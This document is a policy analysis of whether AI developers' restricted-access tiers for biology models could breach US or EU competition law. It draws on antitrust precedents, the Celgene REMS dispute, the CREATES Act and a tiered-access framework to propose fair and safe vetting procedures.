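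Some scholars think regulators should leave such problems to the market for now. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that leaders in digital markets often lose their position suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did. The paper also argues that AI developers usually make non-exclusive deals, which reduces the risk of foreclosure. Truth on the Market's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* adds that "durable market power and demonstrable competitive harm remain elusive" and warns that early intervention could block partnerships and investments that help new competitors grow.

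Barnett was writing about deals between big technology platforms and AI developers, not about access tiers. Barnett's point about non-exclusive deals also applies well to tiers, since many drug companies use several AI suppliers. Barnett also defends those deals as an efficient division of labour. That argument applies less well once AI developers start discovering drugs themselves.

Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, take the opposite view of timing. They argue that keeping a market open to challengers is far easier than reopening it later, and that competition authorities learned this too late with Google, Amazon and others. In the competitive AI industry they describe, each layer of the supply chain has several rivals and no company works on more than one layer. Anthropic and Google both work on more than one layer in drug research, but many efficient companies in other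 industries do the same in their own supply chains, so this justifies little more than attention.

The disagreement is partly about whether authorities would do more harm by intervening too early or too late. Early intervention may discourage a useful model or drug programme, but if authorities wait, small firms may disappear before anyone can prove why. Waiting is riskier in drug research than in coding because a company that loses a patent race cannot rerun it, whereas a coding customer can change models in an afternoon.

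### Is there evidence of harm in drug research?

There is no publicly documented case of a developer refusing, delaying or weakening a drug company's access to help its own drugs or a partner's. No one has shown that a medicine was lost, delayed or made more expensive because a firm could not get access to a restricted model.

The evidence covers only the early steps towards harming competition, such as staggered access and higher costs for small firms. Investors are still funding alternatives. Isomorphic Labs recently raised a record $5 billion and signed a research deal with Merck two days later, according to Capsul News, which published Ellis-Taitt's article. That counts against the idea that OpenAI and Anthropic have closed off the market, although a start-up with five employees cannot raise money on Isomorphic's terms.

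It is also too soon to see the most serious harm. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind less than eight months ago, and patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months. A company that lost a patent race to one of the launch customers in April 2026 might not find out until autumn 2027.

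## Would it break competition law?

Under US law, a developer that decides on its own which biologists to give access runs little legal risk, even if it turns away a rival. A dominant developer would have less freedom in the European Union. Both systems are stricter about agreements between companies, including those made in good faith to keep people safe.

The leading cases are about ski passes, newspapers, dental X-rays and a car's dashboard screen, so applying them to AI models for biology takes some guesswork.

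### When one US company refuses a customer

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition statute, prohibits monopolisation, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by improper means. Section 2 does not stop a company with no monopoly and no realistic chance of one from turning customers away for almost any reason. Even a monopolist can usually choose whom it deals with.

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the best-known exception. Ski Co. owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and had long sold a joint pass with Highlands, which owned the fourth. It pulled out of the joint pass and then refused to sell Highlands its ordinary daily tickets, even at full price. One of its officials explained, "we will not support our competition." The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against Ski Co. The company had passed up immediate income without a convincing business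 reason, so the jury could infer that it had accepted the loss to weaken a smaller competitor.

The Court narrowed monopolists' duty to deal with rivals in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which a customer of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon had not given the rival proper access to its systems. Jing, who used to work at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), writes that the Court doubted that monopolists must deal equally with everyone and worried about judges setting prices. Since then, a plaintiff has had to show that the monopolist gave up profitable business for no reason except to harm competitors.

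Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, sets out the three-part test that a federal court drew from these cases in *FTC v. Facebook*:

1. The monopolist used to deal with the rival voluntarily, and presumably at a profit.
2. It still sells the same product to other, similar customers.
3. It gave up short-term profit to achieve an anticompetitive end, rather than for a valid business purpose.

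The court added that a predatory motive had to be the "only conceivable rationale" for giving up the profit. Slawson applies the test to computing power. A dominant cloud company that cut off every AI developer except its own partner, while it had spare capacity to sell, would probably lose. If it gave the capacity to its own AI division instead, it could probably win even if the division's model hardly improved, because improving the model is a conceivable reason.

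### When US companies make an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a company can breach it without being a monopolist. Read literally, the section would ban every contract, since any contract limits what the parties can do. Courts therefore interpret it as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without studying their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the ways an agreement promotes competition against the ways it suppresses it. Under this rule, a company can defend an agreement only with arguments about competition, however reasonable its other arguments may be.

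A group boycott, in which several companies jointly refuse to deal with someone, can be illegal *per se*. But the Supreme Court has said that the *per se* rule is generally limited to boycotts in which companies with market power cut off suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. Courts normally judge other joint refusals under the rule of reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic ask applicants for similar things, but similarity alone does not breach section 1. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts have refused to treat companies' unspoken adjustment to each other's behaviour as an agreement. Two developers may copy each other's application forms as long as each decides for itself.

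The Department of Justice (DOJ), the FTC and state attorneys general can all enforce these rules. Private companies can also sue under them, and a company that wins can normally collect three times its losses. A small biotechnology firm that could afford the lawyers would not need to persuade a government agency to act.

### Europe's broader duty to supply

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits dominant companies from abusing their position. EU courts normally presume dominance from a lasting market share of at least 50%, but can find it at lower shares. Anthropic's share of business spending on AI models, estimated at 40% across all uses, is too low for that presumption.

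In *Bronner* (1998), a dominant newspaper publisher refused to let a competitor use its home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that the refusal could be abusive only if, among other conditions, access was indispensable to the competitor's business, with no actual or potential substitute. A drug company that could use another developer's model would rarely meet this condition.

In the Android Auto case, the Court set an easier test for some platforms. Android Auto displays smartphone apps on a car's screen, and in 2018 the energy company Enel X asked Google to make it work with JuicePass, an app for finding electric-car chargers. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority later fined it more than €102 million. JuicePass worked well on a phone, so access to the car's screen was not indispensable.

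According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the refusal could still be abusive, because Google had developed Android Auto for other companies to use and access would make the app more attractive. A company that builds something only for itself might invest less if it expected to have to share it, but that concern is much weaker when the company planned to share it from the start.

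The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The CJEU’s Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU in Alphabet and Google* (2025) notes two further points in the judgment. Enel X's growth without Android Auto did not rule out harm to competition, although Google could use it as evidence that there was none. The authority did not have to define precisely the market in which the harm might occur if that market was still developing. Both points would help a biotechnology firm that was still in business and could not yet say which medicines it would have competed to sell.

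OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind for outside customers, and Anthropic sells Mythos to them, so both models resemble Android Auto more than a newspaper's private delivery network. A developer could reply that it built the restricted tier only for a selected group. An EU court might accept this argument, but Google had also opened Android Auto only to certain kinds of app.

The UK prohibits abuse of dominance in almost the same words as Article 102. British courts can take account of EU judgments made since the end of 2020, such as Android Auto, but don't have to follow them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can also investigate a whole market and impose remedies without finding that any company broke the law. Gilbert and Tremolada, in *GenAI and Antitrust*, think such powers could become more important in AI, where ordinary enforcement may seem too slow, but they favour caution to leave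 the technology room to develop.

### Is safety a defence?

The US case most hostile to a safety defence involved the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to quote prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to bid unrealistically low and then do inferior work, which would endanger the public.

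The trial court never investigated whether this was true. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that it did not need to, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The justices called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". They noted that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also do serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the statute. Anyone who thinks an industry is too dangerous for competition has to persuade Congress to exempt it.

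However, the U.S. Supreme Court left individual companies considerable freedom. An engineer could independently decline to discuss prices before understanding a project, and nobody could challenge that decision under the Sherman Act. The Court also noted that lower courts had upheld some marketing restrictions that protected the public and did not harm competition. One of those cases involved a maker of hair products that wanted its professional line sold only to professionals. It is probably the closest US precedent for a developer that sells a hazardous capability only to trained users.

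Eight years later, a group of dentists tried a similar defence. Insurers in Indiana wanted to see patients' X-rays before paying for treatment, so that they could refuse to cover unnecessarily expensive work. The Indiana Federation of Dentists had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson. It forbade its members to send the X-rays, arguing that an X-ray alone is a poor basis for diagnosis and that insurers would wrongly refuse to pay for treatment patients needed.

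The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument on two grounds in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). As in the engineers' case, the dentists could not justify an agreement by claiming that customers would make dangerous choices if competition gave them what they asked for. They also had no evidence that any patient had been harmed. The Court applied the rule of reason rather than condemning the agreement *per se*, but it did not require a detailed market study because the FTC had shown that insurers around Anderson could not get the X-rays.

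The European case of *Hilti* (T-30/89) involved a single dominant company, which made nail guns, the cartridges that power them, and nails. Hilti made its cartridges difficult to buy without its nails, and argued that other companies' nails were unsafe in its guns. In 1991 the EU's Court of First Instance rejected this defence. Britain had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had not asked those authorities to act against its competitors' nails. In the Court's view, it was not a dominant company's job to drive products off the market on its own initiative because it considered them dangerous.

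Hilti's argument would have been stronger if no authority had been responsible for controlling the danger. Governments regulate dangerous pathogens and laboratories, but no regulator decides which scientists may ask an AI model about virology. A developer could fairly say that if it did not control access, nobody would. This defence would weaken if governments set up a licensing system and the developer still applied stricter rules of its own.

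The Android Auto judgment is more favourable to security arguments. A dominant company may refuse access if granting it would compromise the security or integrity of its platform, or if access is technically impossible. Google had no template for apps like JuicePass, meaning a standard design that lets a certain type of app work with Android Auto. The Court held that the lack of a template did not by itself justify refusing access. Unless there was a real security or technical obstacle, Google had to develop one within a reasonable time, and it could charge a fair price for doing so.

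A bioweapon endangers the public rather than a developer's computers, so the Court's words about the platform do not clearly cover it. It would be odd, though, if EU law let a company protect its software from a faulty app but not the public from a mass killing. EU courts also accept "objective necessity" as a general justification, and preventing such an attack is a strong example.

The US cases are harder to overcome. The Court reasoned that customers who can choose freely will weigh safety along with price, but the people at risk from a bioweapon are not the developer's customers. That distinguishes this situation from the dentists' case, where the patients were the customers. It distinguishes it less from the engineers' case, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, and the Court still refused to make an exception.

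### Necessity, proportionality and pretext

Even where the law accepts safety as a justification, the developer must show that the particular restriction is necessary and proportionate. A restriction is necessary if no measure less harmful to competition would protect the public as well. It is proportionate if the harm to competition is not excessive compared with the safety it provides. Slawson quotes a similar standard for section 2, under which conduct can be illegal if it is unnecessary for the benefits a company claims or does disproportionate harm.

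Suppose a developer requires every applicant to own a $150,000 security system. If a small firm could work just as safely on a $10,000 system run by the developer, the requirement is unnecessary. If the cheaper system would be slightly less safe, the developer would have to argue that the requirement is proportionate. A court might accept a high cost for a small reduction in risk because the possible harm is so large, but the developer would still need some evidence that the reduction is real.

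The EU medicines case *Lelos* is an example of a proportionate restriction. Wholesalers in Greece were buying a dominant drug company's products and reselling them in countries where prices were higher. Arnold & Porter explain that the Court of Justice held that the company could not stop supplying the wholesalers entirely, but could limit their orders to make sure that Greek patients had enough. A developer in a similar position might have to give a firm access for part of the firm's work instead of refusing it altogether.

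In the EU, a dominant company has to prove its justification, so a developer might have to show a court the detailed evidence of danger that it keeps from the public. Courts can examine this evidence in confidence, but a developer that refused to produce it would have trouble winning.

A justification is a pretext if it is not the company's real reason. Companies rarely admit to this, so courts look at how they behaved:

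- Ski Co. said that a joint pass was too hard to monitor, but it took part in similar schemes at other resorts. When Highlands offered to pay a national accounting firm to check the figures, Ski Co. refused.
- A founder of the dentists' federation had told colleagues in a speech that "the name of the game is money."
- Google first told Enel X that only media and messaging apps could work with Android Auto, and later cited security and the cost of developing a template.

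A company may have several reasons for a decision, so changing its explanation does not prove that the new one is false. The most damaging evidence against an AI developer would probably be that it rejected a biotechnology firm for lacking a security control but admitted a partner that lacked the same control. A court would then have good reason to doubt that the control was necessary.

### Five cases

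The table applies these tests to five invented cases. The EU column assumes that the developer is dominant, which is uncertain for every current developer.

| What happens | United States | European Union | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer refuses an applicant that fails published security criteria | Almost certainly lawful | Lawful if the criteria are necessary and the developer applies them evenly | Low |
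| A developer refuses a qualified rival of its own drug programme | Hard to challenge unless the rival was already a customer | Probably an abuse if competition suffers | Low in the US, high in the EU |
| A developer promises a partner to keep the partner's competitors out | Rule of reason | Hard to justify | Medium in the US, high in the EU |
| Several developers agree to refuse the same applicants | Possibly illegal *per se* | Likely to breach the rules on agreements unless the developers can justify it | High |
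| A government orders the developer to supply only certain customers | Obeying is lawful | Lawful if EU or national law leaves no choice; less certain for a foreign order | Low |

In the US, a developer acting alone can set its own security criteria and turn away applicants who fail them. Such an applicant has never been a customer, so a claim under section 2 would fail the first part of the *Facebook* test.

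An EU court might look more closely at a refusal if the developer has no procedure for vetting that kind of applicant. A developer with application forms only for institutions resembles Google with templates only for media and messaging apps. A dominant developer might not be able to justify a refusal by saying it has no way to vet the applicant. It might have to create one within a reasonable time, and it could charge for the work. The analogy is stronger for a start-up that competes with the developer's own products than for an independent virologist, because Article 102 protects competition and gives scientists no general right to use a model.

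A firm that develops a competing drug and has passed every security check should have a better case, but in the US it would probably still lose. If the AI developer had never supplied the firm, its claim would again fail the first part of the *Facebook* test. If the developer had supplied the firm and then cut it off, the claim could pass the first two parts, since the developer still sells to other drug companies. It would probably fail the third, because in biology a developer can almost always offer safety as a "conceivable" reason for cutting off a customer.

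The same refusal could be illegal in the EU. If the court treated the model like Android Auto, the rival would not have to prove that the model was indispensable. The developer would have to prove that its refusal was justified, and it could hardly argue that giving the rival access was unsafe after finding the rival qualified. The Court of Justice also treats a failure to answer a request as possible evidence that the company had no justification.

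Exclusive contracts are common and often lawful. A drug company that gives an AI developer two years of unpublished data may reasonably ask it not to help a competitor with the same target the next month. A short-term promise about one target would probably be lawful under the rule of reason, especially if competitors could use another developer's model. A promise to exclude every competitor working on a disease would be much riskier if only three or four firms were working on it.

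Safety would be no defence, because the developer would be excluding those firms for competing with its partner, however well they guarded the model. If the developer told them they had failed a security review, its contract with the partner would be strong evidence that the review was a pretext. In the EU, the promise to the partner could also breach Article 101, which covers agreements and applies even to companies that are not dominant.

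An agreement between developers on **common rules** is the most vulnerable of the five cases to a competition-law challenge, at least if it obliges them to refuse the same applicants. In the first three cases, a rejected firm can try another developer. The agreement would remove that option, and if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all joined, the firm would be left mostly with open-weight models.

Common rules also have the strongest safety argument of the private arrangements. A would-be attacker can apply to every developer and needs only one approval, so the least careful developer sets the level of protection for everyone. Developers might also relax their vetting to win customers from each other. But an agreement to prevent this would rest on the claim that competition leads to dangerous work, which is what the engineers argued in 1978. A developer that excludes a rival to protect its own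 drugs may therefore face less legal risk in the US than three developers that cooperate to stop someone from making a weapon.

Felstead analyses a related problem, in which AI companies agree to pause development when one of their models proves dangerous. Truly independent pauses raise little antitrust concern, but a contract to pause together might count as an agreement to restrict output and be illegal *per se*. If the companies instead made separate agreements with the same outside auditor, which applied objective tests, they would have a better argument for being judged under the rule of reason.

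Developers could also publish a common method for testing an applicant's security and let each company decide what result to require for admission. This would be much safer legally than jointly promising to reject every applicant who scores below a certain level. Sharing the names of customers who have misused a model, as Feldman and colleagues propose, carries a legal risk somewhere between the two. Other developers could still decide for themselves how to respond to a warning, but an agreement to act on every warning would look like a boycott.

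Felstead writes that companies do not violate antitrust law by pausing development when a law or regulation requires it, and the same reasoning should apply to a developer that follows a binding government order about its customers. Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos in June 2026 after such an order.

Informal government encouragement offers less protection. The Indiana dentists argued that their refusal was consistent with state policy on who could evaluate X-rays. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that even if it was, private collusion is immune only when the state actively supervises it. That rule is about US states, but federal officials who merely favour a common list would not be ordering the developers to use it either. Immunity matters most if several developers cooperate, because a single developer does not need it to choose its own customers.

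EU competition law excuses conduct that EU law or a member state's law compels, but it is less clear whether it would excuse conduct compelled by a US order. The Android Auto judgment allows a dominant company extra time when regulation limits what it can do, so a developer waiting for a US export licence would at least have a good explanation for a delay in granting access.

### Could Project Glasswing be an illegal cartel?

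The most direct claim that restricting access to an AI model might breach section 1 concerns cybersecurity. Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Project Glasswing risks such a breach. When Anthropic first restricted Mythos, it gave access to a consortium of more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. They were to use the model only to find and fix weaknesses in important software, and were to share sensitive information and best practices with one another.

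Singh has two main objections. Companies that exchange information may stop competing as hard, and the DOJ has said that exchanging information can be illegal by itself, even if nobody fixes a price. Leaving other companies out could also amount to a joint refusal to deal. For example, Google could use Mythos to secure its browser before the makers of competing browsers had the same chance, and the security company CrowdStrike was a member while smaller security companies were not.

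Singh calls Glasswing "clearly" concerted action. That is a fair description of the information sharing, but less so of the choice of members. If Anthropic chose the members by itself, excluding a company was one seller's decision. Singh's boycott argument would need evidence that the members had agreed with Anthropic, or with each other, to keep others out. Anthropic's later expansion of the programme also makes the consortium look less closed.

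The argument does not apply well to biology. Amgen and Moderna both had early access to GPT-Rosalind, but if each only signed its own contract with OpenAI, they made no agreement with each other. Section 1 covers each of those contracts, and a court would examine any exclusive terms under the rule of reason, but it could not treat the two companies as a cartel just because they have the same supplier.

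That would change if the customers cooperated. Several drug companies might jointly ask a developer to reject a competitor, or each might agree to a restriction after the developer assured it that the others would too. Courts can treat the second arrangement as an agreement among the customers, even if they never meet. A research consortium in which drug companies shared results through a developer would also raise Singh's concern about information, though companies that compete for patents have strong reasons not to share much.

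Singh's point about a head start applies to biology. Unless the head start comes from an agreement among customers, however, a company that started late would usually have to rely on section 2 or Article 102, and its section 2 claim would face the *Facebook* test. Singh also suspects that security can be a pretext. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, as possibly too dangerous, and the large-scale harms it had warned about did not materialise after release. This is a reason to demand evidence from developers, but a mistaken warning about GPT-2 is little guide to whether a far stronger model can help someone make a weapon.

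### Would clearer guidance help?

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, is more concerned that companies may avoid useful safety work because they fear a lawsuit, even one they would win. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. For more than two decades, US companies had official guidelines on collaborating with competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements that were unlikely to do harm. The DOJ and FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

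In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public for views on new guidance. Singh reports that they highlighted emerging technologies and data sharing. New guidelines could explain, for instance, whether developers may warn each other about a suspicious applicant.

Felstead also suggests changing the law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, and a court might treat a joint refusal to supply certain biologists as such an agreement. Felstead proposes that Congress allow these restrictions if they are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, limited in time and open to review.

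Developers can seek assurance without waiting for Congress by describing a planned arrangement to the DOJ and asking for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the DOJ quickly issued several such letters for medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate. Singh and Felstead both recommend the procedure, although Singh mainly wants to restrain Glasswing and Felstead wants to encourage cooperation. If developers planned common admission rules, the DOJ could examine whether the criteria were stricter than safety required, and do so before anyone lost access. A favorable letter would make a government case unlikely, but a company that the developers rejected could still sue.

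## How could access be kept safe without shutting out rivals?

US drug law has already had to address companies that cited safety rules when refusing to supply competitors. For some dangerous medicines, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the seller run a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). According to the FDA's *How To Obtain a Covered Product Authorization* (2022), the strictest programmes may require special training for doctors, certification for pharmacies and a register of patients.

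These programmes can hinder generic drugs, the cheaper copies that other companies sell. To win approval, a generic company has to show that its copy behaves in the body like the original, so it needs samples of the original, which it can normally buy from a wholesaler. If a safety programme keeps the drug away from wholesalers, the generic company has to ask the brand company, which gains nothing from helping a future competitor.

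### The Celgene dispute

Celgene sold thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects but also treats a blood cancer, under the name Thalomid. The generic company Mylan wanted to copy Thalomid and a related drug, Revlimid. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Mylan Pharmaceuticals v. Celgene Corporation* (2014) set out Mylan's account of what happened with Thalomid, which no court had yet tested:

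- **October 2004:** Mylan asks, through an intermediary, to buy samples.
- **December 2005:** Celgene replies that it needs the FDA's agreement.
- **September 2007:** The FDA finds Mylan's safety plans "acceptable".
- **January 2008:** Celgene still refuses, citing concerns "independent of FDA's regulatory oversight", and asks for ten categories of information.
- **April 2009:** The companies agree on how Mylan would cover Celgene's legal liability.
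- **June 2009:** Celgene asks for more documents about Mylan's insurance. Mylan eventually gives up.

With Revlimid, Celgene asked for eight more categories of information in March 2014, after the FDA had accepted Mylan's plans. Mylan sued that year.

Together, these requests kept Mylan waiting for years, though any one of them might have been reasonable, since a company that supplies thalidomide has good reason to ask about insurance. Mylan also alleged that Celgene had gone outside the restricted system to supply research organisations that did not compete with it.

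The FTC warned in *Federal Trade Commission's Brief as Amicus Curiae* that safety procedures could be "exploited by brand drug companies to thwart generic competition". It argued that the court should hear Mylan's claims, but accepted that Celgene might still prove it had a legitimate reason for refusing Mylan.

In December 2014 the judge let the monopolisation claims proceed, even though Celgene had never supplied Mylan. Some other US courts reject such a claim if the two companies had no earlier dealings, so a biotechnology firm that an AI developer had turned away might have a better chance suing in New Jersey than elsewhere.

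In 2018, Celgene tried to end the case without a trial but failed, according to Saiber (2018), one of the law firms that represented Mylan. The following July, it agreed to pay $62 million to settle with Mylan and $55 million to settle a related class action, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Celgene resolves cancer drug antitrust case with Mylan* (2019). No court decided whether Celgene's safety concerns were genuine.

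### How Congress responded

Since 2007, a statute had prohibited brand companies from using these safety programmes to "block or delay" generic drugs. But the Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* (2019) pointed out that the statute included no way to enforce this. The FDA would write to a brand company to confirm that selling samples would not breach the safety programme, but the company could ignore the letter.

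The CREATES Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, gave the FDA's judgement legal force. For a drug with restricted distribution, the U.S. Code now lays down this procedure:

1. The generic company sends the FDA its plans. If it will test the drug on people, it has to show that they will be about as well protected as patients under the drug's safety programme.
2. The FDA has 120 days to authorise the purchase.
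3. The brand company has 31 days from receiving both the request and the authorisation to deliver the samples. It must charge a non-discriminatory price, no higher than the wholesale list price, and cannot add conditions.
4. If the samples do not arrive, the generic company can sue. A court that finds in its favour orders the sale and makes the brand company pay its legal costs. If the brand company had no legitimate business reason for the delay, it also pays a penalty of up to its entire revenue from the drug during that time.

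In return, the brand company is not liable if the generic company handles the drug carelessly.

In the Act's first few years, the FDA issued 60 authorisations and denied only two, according to Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*. Most companies that applied could evidently meet the safety standard, though those with weak plans may not have applied. DLA Piper's *Teva v. Amicus* (2021) describes the first lawsuit, over how much of the drug Galafold Amicus had to supply to Teva. Teva dropped the case once Amicus agreed to supply what it had asked for.

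### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FTC thought an order to supply Mylan would be a modest step, because Celgene would make a single sale of a limited quantity. A drug company with access to Claude Mythos can ask questions for months, and nobody can list them in advance, so AI access is harder to approve beforehand. But the harm from a mistake is easier to limit, because the developer can monitor the customer and cut off its access, while Celgene could not recover a pill once someone had swallowed it.

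Mylan had no substitute for Celgene's samples, but a laboratory that cannot use one AI model may be able to use another. Congress also chose to encourage generic competition in 1984, when it created a faster approval route for generic drugs, but it has made no similar decision about giving drug companies equal access to AI models.

The biggest difference is that the FDA could judge Mylan's safety plans, while no such regulator exists for access to AI models. If Congress copied the CREATES Act without creating or appointing one, judges would have to decide whether a laboratory might help somebody build a weapon, and a wrong decision could lead to far more deaths than a mishandled drug sample.

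### AlphaFold 3

Scientists have already challenged restricted access to a biological AI model. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, but withheld the code. Instead, it offered a free website that limited daily predictions and could not handle most potential drug molecules. In an open letter, scientists protested that they could not properly check the work or build on it. Google DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts, but its sister company Isomorphic Labs had a commercial interest in using the model to design drugs.

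In November 2024, Google DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights. According to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), anybody can use a version of the model online, and people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download it.

AlphaFold 3's terms protect Isomorphic's business better than they protect the public. The remaining restriction is on commercial use, so a university virologist can download the model but a small company working on allergies cannot. Google DeepMind cannot monitor or withdraw the model once someone has downloaded it. The original biosecurity concern may still have been sincere, because Google DeepMind may have concluded that the model posed little danger.

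### Matching the checks to the risk

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They propose that developers sort biological AI tools into four risk levels and check users more thoroughly at each higher level. Downloading a tool would also require stricter checks than using it on a server where somebody can monitor the user.

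| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers proteins or genomes from many species, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
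| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | The same, with a specific project | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

An "identifiable, legitimate" user has a working email address or phone number and belongs to a relevant institution or group. To accept someone's reason for using a tool, the developer would also check their identity, for instance by video call or government ID, and look for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, it would look at grant documents or institutional oversight, or speak to a colleague who knows the plans.

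The virologist in Taiwan whose university would not apply to OpenAI might pass every check for using a level 4 tool on a server. The framework does not require an enterprise-grade security system or a promise to pay the developer's legal costs.

However, Carter and Butchello wrote about specialised design tools, and a general model's wider abilities may justify stricter checks. To use the framework for Claude or GPT-Rosalind, a developer would have to rate subjects and tasks rather than whole models. The framework is still a useful benchmark, and a developer that asks for much more than NTI does should be able to say what extra risk justifies it.

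Carter and Butchello want to balance security with fair access. They warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour established, well-resourced institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than software to judge the evidence. This discretion would help honest but unusual applicants, such as a small laboratory in Nairobi, but it would also let reviewers favour business partners.

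Developers would rate their own tools, so they could also game the risk levels. They could choose a low level to gain more users, or a high one to keep a tool for their own drug programmes. Applicants could game the checks too, most easily at the level where an institutional email address is nearly enough to get access.

The framework would also cost money, mainly for staff to vet users and computers to host the tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, adds that universities reward researchers for releasing code and models openly, so a laboratory that restricted its tool would be paying to run a service that did little for its researchers' careers. Large companies can bear that cost more easily, so managed access could leave them controlling more of the best tools unless research funders pay for hosting, which Carter and Butchello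 recommend.

### A credential that several developers accept

An independent body could vet each applicant once and issue a credential that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all recognised. A small firm would complete one application instead of three. A developer with its own drug programme would no longer decide whether a competitor was trustworthy. The independent body also need not consider whether an applicant was already a developer's customer.

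A shared decision also makes each mistake matter more. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose any reviewer approves 5% of dangerous applicants and rejects 20% of harmless ones, and every applicant seeks access to three developers' models.

| Outcome | Three separate reviews | One shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous applicant gets at least one model | 14% | 5% |
| A dangerous applicant gets all three | 0.01% | 5% |
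| A harmless applicant gets none | 0.8% | 20% |

A shared credential makes it harder for an attacker to gain access to any company's model, but an attacker who obtains one can use all three. It also leaves far more harmless applicants with no access at all. The table exaggerates these differences because it treats the three companies' reviews as independent, when real reviewers would tend to make the same mistakes. A specialist body might also make fewer mistakes than the three companies would. Still, a shared credential needs an appeal procedure, and developers should be free to accept other evidence, which would also lower the antitrust risk.

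Whoever pays for the body could corrupt it. If applicants pay, it has a reason to approve them, especially if they can choose between competing bodies. If developers pay, it may adopt whatever conditions suit them. Public funding avoids both problems but may deter some scientists from applying. Carter and Butchello report that foreign scientists might hesitate to use a platform run by the US government, and that some scientists fear that identifying themselves could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

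Starting with an organisation that already knows its scientists might be easier. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations has committed to a platform for fair access to its own biological AI tools. The coalition could vouch for the teams it funds, though this would not help scientists without such a funder.

### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

A fixed list of requirements would have prevented much of what Mylan complained about. Under such a list, Celgene could have asked for the ten categories of information at the start, but not for more about insurance seventeen months later. None of the AI access programmes mentions an appeal, so a rejected applicant has little chance to correct even a simple mistake.

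The deadlines in the CREATES Act would be too long for AI. The FDA's 120 days and the brand company's 31 add up to about five months, roughly the head start that Amgen had over European competitors with GPT-Rosalind. If closed models lead open-weight ones by about four months, an applicant could receive access just after open-weight models had caught up, when it would be worth little. Reviewers would have to decide ordinary cases within weeks, which would require hiring more of them.

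Developers could weaken a deadline by asking for another document on the last day. Coleman explains in *Overview* that the FDA can ask for more information during its 120 days, but a company must start a new 120-day period if the FDA rejects its request. An AI developer that has its own drugs could abuse a similar rule by rejecting competitors over trivial gaps in their paperwork. The rule could instead let applicants fix minor faults without starting a new review period.

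Written reasons for refusing access carry a safety risk, because an attacker can learn from them what to change. The developer can safely tell an applicant that their laboratory has no biosafety committee, since it would publish that requirement anyway. But if an applicant's questions resemble those of a group the developer is watching, it could give the applicant only a general reason and show the full evidence to an independent reviewer in confidence. Applicants will also write their documents to fit any published criteria, so the reviewer should check some answers with a phone call or a visit.

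### Separating safety staff from drug teams

None of these measures stops a developer from learning the secrets of the customers it admits. To prevent this, the developer needs an information barrier between the staff who investigate misuse and those who develop its own drugs. Safety staff could read a customer's flagged conversation about an antibody, but the drug team could not read it or ask about it. The drug team would also have no say in admissions and would not see who had applied, because even an application can reveal what a competitor is working on.

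The barrier should let warnings pass in one direction, from drug designers to the safety team. The team needs to know at once if a designer discovers that the model can do something dangerous.

Such a barrier costs more in biology than in most fields, because the experts who can judge whether a flagged conversation makes scientific sense are also the ones a drug programme wants to hire. A company that bars them from doing both jobs has to employ more of them.

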